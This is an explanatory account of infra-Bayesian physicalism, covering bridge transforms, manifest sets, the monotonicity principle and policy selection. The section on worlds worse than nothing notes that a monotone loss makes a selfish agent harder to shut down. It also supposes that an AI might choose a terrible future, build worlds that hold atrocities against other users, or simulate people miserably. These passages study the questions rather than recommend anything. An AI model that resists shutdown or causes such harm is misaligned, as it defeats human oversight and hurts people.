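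A lemma in the same appendix provides a check on the manifest sets. Remapping the computational universes in a member of Br(Θ), then deleting every outcome whose new universe is outside its manifest set, gives another member of Br(Θ). So if a manifest set contains two universes, the answer must allow either to be the correct one. For the lit lamp, an answer that includes (1,0) with the manifest set {(1,0), (0,1)} must also include (0,1) with that set. Ogren interprets this to mean that a belief can't contain the fact that 7×9 is 63 unless 7×9 is computed somewhere.

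Proposition 2.7 limits how large a manifest set can be. For each physical state, the set can contain only computational universes that the hypothesis allows together with that state. In one example, a program outputs 0, 1 or 2, and an unreliable bell can ring only if the output is 1 or 2. The hypothesis doesn't specify the probability that the bell works. If the bell is silent, all three outputs are possible, so the largest manifest set is {0,1,2}. If it rings, only 1 and 2 are possible, so the largest is {1,2} and the program is partly realised. An answer of {0,1,2} with a ringing bell would be wrong, because the remapping that sends everything to 0 would then produce a ringing bell with output 0, which the hypothesis forbids.

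This check is quick but can be weak because it ignores probabilities. The indicator light from the previous section can be green or red after either output, so the proposition allows the manifest set {0,1} in every case. The full transform allows at most 0.7 of the mass on that set.

Applying the transform a second time should add nothing. Proposition 2.8 replaces the physical state with the manifest set. If that set contains (1,0) and (1,1), it is compatible with exactly those two universes, so by Proposition 2.7 the new manifest set can't be larger than the old one. The old set itself passes the test, so it is the largest new set. Once a user has the manifest sets, the physical states therefore hold no further information about computations. Kosoy's suggestion that a later formulation might do without Φ is based on this result.

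The last check on a single answer applies when the user learns a mathematical fact. By Proposition 2.14, the user can suppose the fact before or after the transform and get the same result, provided that they also remove the excluded universes from every manifest set. Suppose the lamp is lit and the user learns that 91 is 7×13, so that Q outputs 0. Removing (0,1) from the set {(1,0), (0,1)} leaves only (1,0). Supposing the fact before the transform gives the same answer, because the lamp can then be lit only when P outputs 1. The lamp therefore realises P. Q also counts as realised, but only because the hypothesis now contains its output.

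### Describing the world in more detail

Kosoy pointed out to Filan that one can describe the same universe in terms of tennis balls, people, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and that a finer description may contain programs that a coarser one misses. For example, a description of the alarm that covers only its sound leaves three universes possible. A finer description might include the alarm's two input wires, one live when P outputs 1 and the other live when Q does. If P's wire is live and Q's is dead, only (1,0) remains possible, and both programs are realised.

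Proposition 2.10 covers the general case. Let t be the function that takes each detailed state to its coarse version, here by forgetting the wires. Then

(id × t)∗ Br(Θ) ⊆ Br((id × t)∗ Θ).

On the left-hand side, the user applies the transform to the detailed description and then discards the detail, while on the right the user discards the detail first. A smaller ultracontribution leaves fewer possibilities open, so the left-hand side is at least as informative as the right. If a user adds detail and finds that a program is no longer realised, the user has made a mistake.

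The result seems to require a description of every atom before anyone can trust the answer, but Proposition 2.11 lets the user leave some details out. Extra detail reveals no further computation if it depends on the programs only through the coarse state. Suppose the alarm's pitch varies at random whenever it sounds. Someone who knows that the alarm is sounding could simulate the pitch with dice, without running P or Q, so adding the pitch to the description doesn't change the manifest sets. The same holds if the user doesn't know how the pitch behaves and represents it by total ignorance. The user still has to judge which details are like the pitch and which are like the wires, and build that judgement into the hypothesis before applying the transform.

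### Averaging hypotheses

The previous section described a lamp that might be wired either way round, and the mistake of averaging the two possibilities before applying the transform. Kosoy and Appel's version has one program with output 0 or 1 and one physical bit. The pair 01 means output 0 with physical bit 1. Under Θ₁ the bit equals the output, so only 00 and 11 are possible. Under Θ₂ the bit is the opposite of the output, so only 01 and 10 are possible. Neither hypothesis includes any other constraint. Under either one, each value of the bit is compatible with only one output, so by Proposition 2.7 the program is certain to be realised.

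A member of the equal mixture is half of a member of Θ₁ plus half of a member of Θ₂. Two members of the mixture are enough to wash the record away:

| Half from Θ₁ | Half from Θ₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all on 00 | all on 01 | output 0, bit random |
| all on 11 | all on 10 | output 1, bit random |

The next candidate has output 0 and manifest set {0,1}, with mass 0.5 on each value of the bit. A remapping either leaves the output at 0, which gives the first result in the table, or changes it to 1, which gives the second. The mixture contains both, so the candidate passes with all its mass on "not realised".

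With unequal weights, the mixture still limits the mass on "not realised". If Θ₁ has weight 0.9 and Θ₂ has 0.1, the mixture allows at most 0.1 on 10 and at most 0.1 on 01, because only Θ₂ permits those pairs. Sending everything to 1 therefore limits the "not realised" mass with bit 0 to 0.1, and sending everything to 0 does the same for bit 1. The greatest total mass on "not realised" is then 0.2, or in general twice the smaller weight. Transforming each hypothesis before averaging always gives 0.

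The average of the transforms always lies inside the transform of the average (Proposition 2.12). This is the formal version of the rule that averaging before applying the transform never creates information.

Separate state spaces prevent the loss. If the bit carries a label for its hypothesis, the physical states are 0₁ and 1₁ under Θ₁ and 0₂ and 1₂ under Θ₂. In the labelled mixture, 0₁ is compatible only with output 0 and 0₂ only with output 1. The other two states are also compatible with only one output each, so the program is realised throughout the mixture. The proof of the general result, Proposition 2.13, splits a member of the mixture's transform by label and divides each part by its hypothesis's weight. Each part must then pass the test for its own hypothesis, because the test includes loss functions that are zero on every state of the other hypothesis.

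The labels correspond to something physical. The lamp's label is its wiring, which a fuller description of the world would already include. Cryptographers rely on the same effect in the one-time pad, a code that combines each bit of a message with a random key bit. The coded bit gives no information about the message until it is combined with the key, which recovers the message bit completely. Likewise, the world realises the program when its description includes both the coded bit and the key, but not when it includes only the coded bit.

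These checks catch mistakes, but they don't establish that the bridge transform is the right definition. Suppose a crude rule always pairs the correct universe y with the manifest set {y}, so that every program counts as realised in every world. This rule gives back the original belief, never exceeds what the physical state leaves open, adds nothing when applied twice, and behaves properly under added detail and averaging. It fails on the sticker example, where "not realised" should be able to have all the mass but gets none. So the case for the bridge transform also rests on the worked examples with the light and the sticker. Ogren lists finding a set of properties that exactly one transform satisfies as future work.

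### What counts as the same computation

Suppose the user adds a program S, which outputs 1 if the outputs of P and Q differ and 0 if they agree. Γ grows from four elements to eight, but the hypothesis should allow only the four in which S has the right relation to P and Q. By Proposition 2.15, the user can leave S out, apply the transform, and fill in its output afterwards. With S's output in third place, the lit lamp's manifest set becomes {(1,0,1), (0,1,1)}. S is realised, although P and Q are not. The entanglement of P and Q is the same fact as the realisation of S, but it appears on a list of realised programs only if the user included S.

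This result also applies to two programs that compute the same thing by different methods, such as finding 7×9 by adding seven nines or by adding nine sevens. If the hypothesis allows only universes where the programs agree, anything that realises one also realises the other. But if the user hasn't proved that they agree, the hypothesis may allow universes where they differ, and a device that adds nines then realises only the program that adds nines.

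A critic once asked Kosoy whether people switch to a different algorithm when they drink alcohol. On this account, the answer can vary by input. A drunken brain realises both the sober and the drunken program on inputs where the two give the same response under the hypothesis, but only the drunken one where the hypothesis allows their responses to differ.

All this follows because Γ contains outputs but no steps. Suppose a printer calculates the 81 products from 1×1 to 9×9 and prints them in a table. Each entry depends on its product, so the table realises all 81 products even if nobody reads it. A calculator that has never been switched on realises none of them. Likewise, a table of what a person would reply to every possible question would count as running the programs for those replies. Anyone who thinks a mind requires the right internal process will find this hard to accept.

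The objection is somewhat weaker because a physical state covers the whole history of the universe. The entries in a table normally depend on the products because somebody calculated the products earlier. That calculation already realised the products, so the table adds nothing. But the theory doesn't require a calculation. A hypothesis under which the right entries appear without one, whatever the products are, would still realise the products.

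A user who cares about the steps can enter them as separate programs. For the sum of seven nines, the steps are the partial sums 9, 18, 27 and so on. A device that writes down each partial sum realises them all, while one that shows only the final 63 may leave them unrealised. This difference is possible only if the hypothesis leaves the partial sums uncertain even when the product is known. If the hypothesis includes the fact that the third partial sum is three sevenths of the product, then by Proposition 2.15 realising the product also realises that partial sum.

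Even a full list of steps leaves out where they happened, in what order and how fast. For example, a teacher may want every pupil to do a long division instead of copying it from a neighbour. If one pupil does the work, every intermediate result is realised, so the manifest set for the division is the same whether or not the others copied. To tell the cases apart, the teacher would have to add programs for the pupils' own thinking.

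### Programs that run on a condition

Suppose a computer runs a computationally intensive simulation exactly when a quick test program returns 0. Ogren's Proposition 4 implies that the test must be at least partly realised, whether or not the simulation runs. Let A be the set of computational universes in which the test returns 0. If the correct universe belongs to A exactly when the manifest set realises the simulation, then every manifest set lies either entirely inside A or entirely outside it.

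Suppose some manifest set contained one universe inside A and one outside. Because universes within a manifest set are interchangeable, the belief would have to allow either to be the correct one, with the manifest set unchanged. The manifest set alone determines whether the simulation is realised, so the simulation would be realised in both cases or in neither. This contradicts the condition, under which the simulation is realised in only one case.

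If the test has two possible outputs, it is fully realised whether or not the simulation runs. If it can return 0, 1 or 2, it is fully realised when the simulation runs, since only 0 is left. When the simulation doesn't run, the manifest set may still contain both 1 and 2, in which case the test is only partly realised. Under a weaker condition, where the simulation runs only if the test returns 0 but sometimes fails to run even then, the test is certain to be realised only when the simulation runs.

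Using the proposition requires a belief that can rule out that the simulation is running, so the belief has to come from the conservative transform.

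## Choosing between the liberal and the conservative version

With the liberal bridge transform, an agent can never establish that a program isn't running. An agent that judges its options by the worst case therefore gains nothing from a computation's absence, even if it wants the computation to be absent. The conservative version from 2025 removes this limit but loses some of the liberal version's attractive properties.

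### Why the liberal version never rules a computation out

Take any member of Br(Θ) and move some of its mass from a triple (y, α, x) to (y, α′, x), where α′ is a smaller manifest set that still contains y. By Proposition 2.4, the result is another member of Br(Θ). Since a smaller manifest set means more computation, a user can always add computation to an acceptable answer and get another acceptable answer. Kosoy and Appel call this downward closure. (Ultracontributions are also downward-closed in another sense, which concerns lowering the numbers and leaves the manifest sets alone.)

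The proof relies on the deletion step in the definition. In the sticker example, suppose a candidate puts all its mass on output 0 with the manifest set {0,1}. The remapping that sends everything to 1 leaves all the mass on output 1, which the hypothesis allows. If the user moves the mass to the manifest set {0}, the same remapping deletes it. The hypothesis allows that too, because it allows any contribution with smaller numbers. In general, shrinking a manifest set can only make the remappings delete more, so a candidate that passed the test still passes.

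Kosoy and Appel accept this result because a closer look at the world might always reveal another computation. Suppose a hypothesis describes a sealed box as a single physical state and leaves a program's output completely open. A finer description of the box includes a display that shows the output, so under this description the program is certain to be realised. By Proposition 2.10, the finer description's answer must lie inside the coarse one's once we drop the display. The coarse answer must therefore include the possibility that the program is realised.

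The same argument works for every hypothesis, because a finer description could always contain a hidden display. Any transform that satisfies Proposition 2.10 and recognises a working display must therefore allow for the possibility that any given program is running.

Proposition 2.9 is the corresponding rule for learning something without changing the set of physical states. If a user learns a fact that removes some members from a hypothesis, the transformed belief may lose members but can't gain any:

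if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂).

This follows from the definition, because a candidate passes if all its remapped versions are in the hypothesis, and everything in the smaller hypothesis is also in the larger one.

Kosoy told Filan that an agent of this kind keeps looking for finer descriptions of the world and can never be sure that none is left. Below the level of quantum fields there might be something unknown that encodes a great many suffering people. The agent can't exclude this, so at best it has Knightian uncertainty about whether those computations are running.

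### The monotonicity principle

An agent with such beliefs can't act on every loss function. Suppose that L gives the loss for each pair of a correct computational universe y and a manifest set α. Define a second loss function by

L_max(y, α) = the largest value of L(y, α′) over all α′ with y ∈ α′ ⊆ α.

L_max assigns each situation the worst loss that could result if the world contained more computation and the programs' outputs stayed the same. By Proposition 3.1, L_max and L have the same worst expected loss under a downward-closed belief.

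To see why, we can take a member of the belief with the worst expected loss under L_max and move all its mass from each manifest set to whichever smaller set has the greatest loss under L (or leave it in place if no smaller set is worse). By Proposition 2.4, the result is still a member, and its expected loss under L equals the original member's expected loss under L_max. The worst case under L is therefore at least as bad as under L_max, and it can't be worse because L_max is never below L.

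The agent therefore makes the same choices as an agent whose loss function is L_max. L_max obeys the monotonicity principle, which says that realising more computations never increases the loss, because doing so shrinks the manifest set and leaves no new sets to maximise over. Kosoy and Appel let the user choose any loss function, but since the transform treats it as a monotone one anyway, they suggest requiring monotone functions from the start.

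Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory and can't go from one room to the other. Program R is the agent choosing an action after seeing red, and program G is the agent choosing after seeing green. The universe may run neither program, one of them or both. Under the principle, running neither must be the worst case and running both must be the best, allowing for ties.

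Suppose that the agent likes green, hates red and would rather have no experience than be in the red room. The losses in the middle column represent these preferences, and the last column shows the losses after the replacement. (Like Kosoy, the table ignores manifest sets in which the programs are entangled or only partly realised.)

| What the universe runs | Original loss | Loss after the replacement |
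|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| G only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If neither program has to run, either or both might still be running, so the worst case is 0.9, the highest of the four original losses. If only R has to run, G might be running too, but that would lower the loss to 0.6, so the worst case is still 0.9. If only G has to run, R might be running too, which would raise the loss from 0.2 to 0.6. If both have to run, no further computation is possible in this example.

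The agent originally preferred non-existence to the red room by 0.4. It is now indifferent between them, and would choose the red room if non-existence had any extra loss. It also originally preferred non-existence, with a loss of 0.5, to a universe that runs both programs, with a loss of 0.6. It now prefers the universe that runs both, because the loss for non-existence has risen to 0.9.

The change also affects gambles. Suppose a door leads to the red room with probability 0.9 and to the green room with probability 0.1, and an agent that stays outside has no experience. Under the original losses, going through the door has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, so the agent stays outside for a loss of 0.5. Under the new losses, going through the door has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87 and staying outside has a loss of 0.9, so the agent goes in, as it would for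 any nonzero chance of the green room.

The principle also applies to other people's experiences. Filan asked about two programs, one a happy man enjoying life and the other an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. Kosoy confirmed that the agent can't want the second program not to run and can at best be indifferent to whether it runs.

Suppose an agent has a loss of 5 if neither program runs, the unhappy life adds 10, and the happy one subtracts 1. Somebody offers to run both or neither. The original loss is 14 if both run and 5 if neither does, so the agent should refuse. But if it refuses, the worst case is that the unhappy program is running anyway without the happy one, for a loss of 15. The agent therefore accepts, because accepting guarantees that the happy life runs, and the unhappy one might be running whatever the agent does.

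This result requires more than worst-case reasoning. Kosoy has pointed out that the agent's uncertainty must also be broad enough to allow anything to be simulated somewhere. The result also depends on IBP not counting copies. If it did count them, a second run of the unhappy life could add to the loss even when a hidden run already existed.

The principle leaves the agent some room to care about the outputs of programs, because it only compares situations in which the outputs are the same. For example, an agent could prefer a simulated negotiation to end in peace rather than war, if its decision affects that output. Kosoy doubts that this changes the overall picture much.

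### Worlds worse than nothing

Kosoy explained the consequences without symbols to a reader of the 2021 post. The destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating another world with no causal connection to this one can never do net harm. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad. Kosoy and Appel noted that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

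The reader then asked how such a framework could model humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the end of the universe. Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know". The 2021 post had already listed four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

The idea at the top of the list was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and it took people many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. If so, a model of human values might need a theory of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe. Such a theory might, for example, add a rule to each hypothesis that predicts which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. Kosoy later sketched an AI that treats its user as a privileged agent in this way, with a loss function that can be non-monotone in the user's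 experiences. The drawback is that every hypothesis again needs a bridge rule for the user.

Kosoy and Appel also considered that something might be wrong with the formalism. One simple way to avoid the principle was to keep only the members of the transformed belief with the largest manifest sets, but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. The conservative transform develops this idea.

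They also raised the possibility that nobody can be certain what death is like. An agent has never died before, so an open-minded one gives some probability to an afterlife. Suppose that the agent in the rooms example assigns a 1% chance to waking up in the green room after death, and that it loses this chance if it stays in the red room. Death then has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.897, slightly less than the red room's 0.9. The agent now prefers death to the red room, as some people would. But it prefers death because it hopes for something better, while a person who prefers oblivion to torture may expect nothing afterwards.

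The last option on the list was to accept the consequences. One reader later argued for this on evolutionary grounds. Evolution may have given people such a strong aversion to certain kinds of suffering that, as a side effect, they can prefer not existing. A mind with unlimited computing power might never have acquired that preference. This could explain where the preference came from, but it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake.

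Kosoy and Appel also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. They imagined an AI that has learned its user's loss function but acts on a monotone version of it. If the AI has to choose between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, it may choose the worse future. But if those are the only options left, something has probably gone terribly wrong already. The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. Kosoy and Appel thought it would usually have no incentive to do this, but they gave the exception of an AI that serves several users. It could make a separate world for each user, and Alice's might contain atrocities against Bob.

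This argument is weakest where suffering is a by-product of something useful. An AI that plans by simulating people in detail might make some of them miserable, and a monotone loss function would give it no reason to choose a method that avoids this. Kosoy and Appel said the question needed more careful analysis and that they could easily have overlooked ways for things to go wrong.

About a year after the post appeared, Kosoy wrote that the apparent conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection to the formalism, and that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". IBP was still Kosoy's best guess about naturalised induction.

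### How the conservative version works

Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* starts by asking which beliefs about computation make sense at all, however an agent arrived at them. Ogren calls such a belief a computationalist hypothesis. It is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions:

1. The manifest set α always contains the correct computational universe y.
2. If the user takes any member of the belief, remaps its computational universes and deletes every outcome whose new universe is outside its manifest set, the result is also a member.

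Every belief that the liberal transform produces has the second property, which the previous section used to check manifest sets. Ogren makes this property part of the definition. If there are three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3, a belief that allows certainty in (1, {1,2,3}) must also allow certainty in (2, {1,2,3}) and (3, {1,2,3}). But the definition doesn't require it to allow certainty in (1, {1}). The belief can therefore be certain that the world carries no information about which universe is correct, whereas no belief from the liberal transform can be certain of this.

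Ogren shows that mixtures, intersections and convex hulls of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist, and takes this as weak evidence that the concept is natural. The result about mixtures is also useful because an agent has to average over many hypotheses about physics.

The remaining task is to get from a belief about physics to a computationalist hypothesis without letting in every possible extra computation. This requires an order for comparing candidates, which Ogren calls the information order. One triple is at or below another if they have the same x and y and the first triple's manifest set is contained in the second's. One contribution is at or below another if each portion of its mass can be matched with a portion of the other's mass at or above it. A higher position means a larger manifest set and therefore less computation, so the order's name can mislead.

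A member of Br(Θ) is maximal if no other member is above it. In a maximal member, it is impossible to move mass to a larger manifest set, or to add mass, without violating the hypothesis. The conservative bridge transform, CBr(Θ), uses these members as follows:

1. Apply the liberal transform and keep only the maximal members of Br(Θ).
2. Apply every remapping to each of them, with the usual deletions, and collect all the results.
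3. Add all weighted averages of these results, and all limits of such averages.
4. Add every contribution that can be formed by lowering the numbers in the contributions collected so far.

Step 2 ensures that the result meets the second condition for a computationalist hypothesis. Steps 3 and 4 turn the collection into an ultracontribution. Step 4 lowers the numbers but doesn't change the manifest sets, so it doesn't bring back the extra computations that step 1 removed. Kosoy informally reads this to mean that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

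Suppose physics ignores a program, as in the sticker example, and the program has two possible outputs, with total ignorance about which is correct. The liberal answer contains every contribution in which y belongs to α. The maximal contributions among these put all their mass on the manifest set {0,1}, so the conservative answer contains only contributions with that manifest set. The next table shows the worst expected loss for two agents, one that wants the program not to run and one that wants it to.

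| Loss function | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the program is realised, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if the program is not realised, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions give different results only for the first agent. Under the liberal version, that agent has a worst expected loss of 1 in every world, so it has no reason to prevent the program from running. Under the conservative version, it has a loss of 0 in this world and 1 in a world where a reliable calculator runs the program, so it has a reason to leave the calculator switched off.

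The two versions agree for every loss function that is never negative and obeys the monotonicity principle, as they do in the second row. Moving mass to larger manifest sets can't lower the expected loss of such a function, so some maximal member always has the highest expected loss. CBr(Θ) contains all the maximal members and nothing outside Br(Θ), so both versions give the same worst expected loss. A user with such a loss function can therefore keep the liberal version, but the choice matters to a user who wants some computation not to happen.

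In the rooms example, the conservative version restores the original losses. If the agent ceases to exist and nothing else in the hypothesis depends on R or G, its loss is 0.5, so it will choose this over the red room, where its loss is 0.9. The simulated people in the AI's plans also count again. Ogren says that if a detailed simulation of a person could cause a significant loss, a physicalist agent would use rules of thumb to predict the person's reaction instead. An agent with this motive needs a belief in which the detailed simulation can be absent.

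The conservative version also narrows the answer for the indicator light. Every full-mass member now has exactly 0.7 on "not realised", whereas 0.7 was only the maximum under the liberal version. But some members with less total mass divide it differently, and they can still affect a worst-case loss.

The conservative transform leaves every computationalist hypothesis unchanged if the user treats the manifest set as the physical state. It can therefore produce any such hypothesis from a suitable belief about physics, including hypotheses under which certain programs are definitely not running.

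### What the repair costs

The conservative version violates the rule that learning more should never add possibilities. Ogren gives a counterexample with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. The hypothesis of an agent that knows nothing contains every contribution on the two universes. The agent then learns that universe 1 is correct, so its new hypothesis is a subset of the old one.

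| | Liberal version allows | Conservative version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | (1,{1}), (2,{2}), (1,{1,2}), (2,{1,2}) | (1,{1,2}), (2,{1,2}) |
| After learning | (1,{1}) | (1,{1}) |

Learning the fact removes three of the four pairs in the liberal column. In the conservative column, it removes both pairs and introduces (1,{1}), which the earlier belief had excluded. An agent that wants to avoid a computation that distinguishes the two universes has a worst expected loss of 0 before it learns the fact and 1 afterwards.

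The new belief is reasonable in one respect. On this theory, an agent can't know which universe is correct unless something has computed it, so the news should shrink the manifest set. The earlier belief is the problem. As Ogren reads the two versions, a completely ignorant agent allows every combination of computation and physics under the liberal version, but is confident under the conservative version that the two are unconnected. Under the conservative version, an agent that has never considered whether a program might be running therefore becomes certain that it isn't.

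The sealed box causes the same problem. The conservative version rules out that the program is realised under the coarse description, but makes it certain under the description with the display. If the agent starts with the coarse description and later looks inside, it finds something it had ruled out. A user of the conservative version therefore has to make sure the hypotheses include every place where an unwanted computation might be running.

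Under the conservative version, the prior lets an agent weigh the risk of hidden computations like any other risk, but only for computations that some hypothesis describes. Suppose that an agent gives probability 0.9 to a hypothesis in which the box is empty and 0.1 to one in which it contains a computer running an unwanted program. The loss is 1 if the program runs. Under the conservative version, the worst expected loss is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.1 to make sure that the box was empty. Under the liberal version, the loss is 1 whatever the probabilities are.

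In 2021, Kosoy and Appel rejected the easy workaround because it broke Propositions 2.9 and 2.10, and they expected this to interfere with learning in some way. Ogren's version adds the remapping step, which produces a consistent belief about computation but doesn't restore either proposition. Nobody appears to have settled whether losing them matters. Kosoy has since written that good behaviour under finer descriptions is probably important for learning but isn't known to be necessary.

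Kosoy has also sketched a definition of learning for the new kind of hypothesis, in which the agent learns about mathematics by running experiments on a trusted computer and has a fixed prior about the physical universe. This might make changing descriptions of physics less important, but the theory still lacks regret bounds, guarantees about how much an agent loses while it learns.

Kosoy thinks that part of the old restriction still applies after the repair. An agent can learn that a program is running, because it can find the place where the program's output makes a difference, but it can't confidently learn from experience that a program is running nowhere, since no series of observations covers every place where the program might be. Under the conservative version, an agent can believe that a computation is absent, but that belief has to come largely from its prior.

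## Asking what would happen if the agent acted differently

An agent that knows what the universe computes still has to compare its options, and it will take only one of them. If the agent is a program, this comparison involves reasoning from a false mathematical statement. Suppose that a robot's code, run on everything the robot has seen so far, outputs "left". Asking what would happen if the robot went right means asking what would follow if the same program, given the same input, had a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 7×9 were 42.

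Ordinary logic doesn't help an agent work out what would happen if it acted differently, because anything follows from a false statement. In a puzzle known as the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. If it first proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", since the "if" part is false. It then takes the $5 because of that proof.

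Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, named two ideas that a better theory could build on, and IBP uses both. One is logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would follow if a logical fact were different. The other is policy selection, in which the agent chooses a complete plan for everything it might observe instead of choosing one action at a time.

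### Supposing an output

To suppose that a program outputs 0, an IBP agent keeps only the contributions that assign zero probability to every other output. The agent in the urn example did the same when it supposed that the ball was red. An agent can reason this way about its own actions only if it has Knightian uncertainty about what it will do.

Suppose that going left gives the robot a loss of 2, and going right takes it over a cliff and gives it a loss of 10. The table shows the worst expected loss of each option under three beliefs about the robot's own output.

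| Belief about its own output | Supposing left | Supposing right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | 2 | 10 | left |
| 0.9 left, 0.1 right | 1.8 | 1 | right |
| Certainly left | 2 | 0 | right |

The robot that is certain it will go left instead turns right and drives off the cliff. No contribution in its belief assigns any mass to "right", so supposing "right" leaves only the contribution that is zero everywhere, and going right appears to have zero loss. Kosoy calls this outcome "Nirvana" and gives it as a second reason, besides the failure of the bridge transform, why IBP can't use ordinary probability distributions. Under total ignorance, each option keeps a contribution with total mass one, so the robot compares the real losses.

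The robot may know its own source code, but its hypothesis must not include what the code outputs. One critic of infra-Bayesianism thought that a decision theory gives less insight into good reasoning if its agents don't assign probability one to what they can prove, because logical reasoning is an important part of rationality. Kosoy asked for a case where this would make an agent do badly. The critic didn't expect to find one, and said the complaint was about insight rather than performance.

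### The loss of a policy

The agent evaluates each policy π in three steps:

1. Transform the whole prior, which gives a belief about pairs (y, α) of a correct computational universe and a manifest set.
2. Find the set Cπ of pairs that are consistent with the policy, and keep only the contributions whose mass lies entirely on those pairs.
3. Take the highest expected loss among the contributions that remain.

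In symbols, the loss of the policy is

L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤Cπ)(L).

Here L is the loss function and ⊤Cπ is the set of all contributions on Cπ. Writing (L) after a set of contributions means taking the highest expected loss in that set. The agent follows the policy with the lowest result.

When the agent supposes that it follows a certain policy, it leaves the manifest sets as they are. By contrast, a user who learns a mathematical fact, such as that 91 is 7×13, removes from every manifest set the universes that the fact rules out. If the agent trimmed the sets in this way to fit a complete policy, each of its own programs would have the same output throughout every manifest set and would therefore count as realised. Every policy would then seem to make the universe run the agent on every possible input.

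Kosoy told Filan that the formalism is updateless, meaning that the agent chooses a policy in advance and never revises its prior. The policy can still prescribe different actions after different observations.

### Which choices a policy covers

The formula depends on which pairs count as consistent with a policy. Under Kosoy and Appel's "naive" definition (1.4), a pair is consistent with π if, in the computational universe y, the agent's code outputs the action π prescribes for every possible history. The agent's memory is one of these histories, so the definition also covers a copy of the agent that somebody starts with false memories.

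Suppose an agent sends one sample of well water to a laboratory on Monday and another on Tuesday, and decides on Wednesday whether to drink. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses, and the laboratory reports correctly under both. Under the first, the well is clean, drinking has a loss of 0, and going thirsty has a loss of 4. Under the second, the well is foul and the agent goes thirsty, but on Wednesday a prankster starts a copy of the agent that remembers two clean reports. If the copy decides to drink, the prankster does damage that adds 10 to the loss.

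The table compares two policies that differ only in what the agent does after two clean reports. Its last two columns use the "fair" definition, which Kosoy and Appel adopt instead.

| After two clean reports | Clean well | Foul well, naive | Average, naive | Foul well, fair | Average, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 0 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Don't drink | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 9 |

Under the naive definition, the agent refuses to drink because drinking would also make the deceived copy drink. More reports don't help, since the prankster can give a copy memories of a hundred clean reports as easily as two. Because the agent can't trust its memory, it can't learn from experience.

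The fair definition (1.5) limits the policy to certain histories. For a given pair (y, α), a history h counts if it meets two conditions:

1. For every earlier action recorded in h, the agent's code outputs that action in every computational universe in α, given the part of h that came before it.
2. Whatever the agent's computer has reported in h is compatible with y.

A pair is consistent with π if, in y, the code outputs the action π prescribes after every history that counts. Under the first condition, a history counts only if the agent's earlier choices in it are realised and match its memory of them. The copy remembers sending a second sample on Tuesday after one clean report. In the world with the foul well, nobody ran the agent's code on a single clean report, so that choice isn't realised and the policy doesn't constrain what the copy does. In the worst case the copy drinks, whichever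 policy the agent follows. The extra 10 now appears in both rows, so it no longer affects the comparison, and the agent drinks.

This protection fails if the prankster runs the copy from Monday onwards and gives it a false report each day. Every choice in the copy's memory would then be realised, so the policy would cover the copy, and the agent would go thirsty again, as under the naive definition. The agent's only defence against such a complete simulation is a prior that assigns that hypothesis a low probability.

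Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain of memories. Kosoy answered that only the sequence of actions and observations matters, so the history is continuous if the sequence resumes where it stopped, no matter how long the gap is.

The second condition concerns the computer the formalism gives the agent to run programs. If the computer reports that 7×9 is 42, then in any computational universe where the product is 63, the policy doesn't cover what the agent does after that report. Without this condition, the agent would have to allow for choices it might make after a malfunction and have the same trouble learning from its computer as from its memory.

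Kosoy and Appel called the fair definition tentative because they had only one result that supported it. They showed that whether a pair is consistent with a policy doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes after impossible histories, in which the agent remembers doing something the policy would not have had it do. The earlier agent, which acts three times and has two actions and two observations, has 21 histories, but any one policy can lead to only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of them. Two policies that agree on those seven always have the same loss, even if they differ on the other 14. Under the naive definition, the loss can depend on what the policy prescribes after any of the 21.

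That is a sensible property, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn. Kosoy described to Filan the kind of theorem that would show this. If the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, without losing anything by doing so, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. IBP still lacks such theorems, and in 2025 Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory IBP's biggest hole. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the framework's definitions as "not set in stone".

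### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard test of how a theory handles an agent whose choice somebody else can predict. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

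Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. The boxes' contents are already fixed, and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent should take both. Agents who do this get $1,000, while those who take one box get $1,000,000.

In IBP, the loss function depends only on the computational universe and the manifest set, and neither includes money. The agent therefore has to observe the payout for it to affect the loss. The agent chooses, sees how much it has received, and then takes some further action. If it one-boxes and receives the million, the universe runs its code on the input "took one box, received $1,000,000", and the loss function assigns the loss to that computation. The further action must make some physical difference, because otherwise the universe wouldn't count as running the program.

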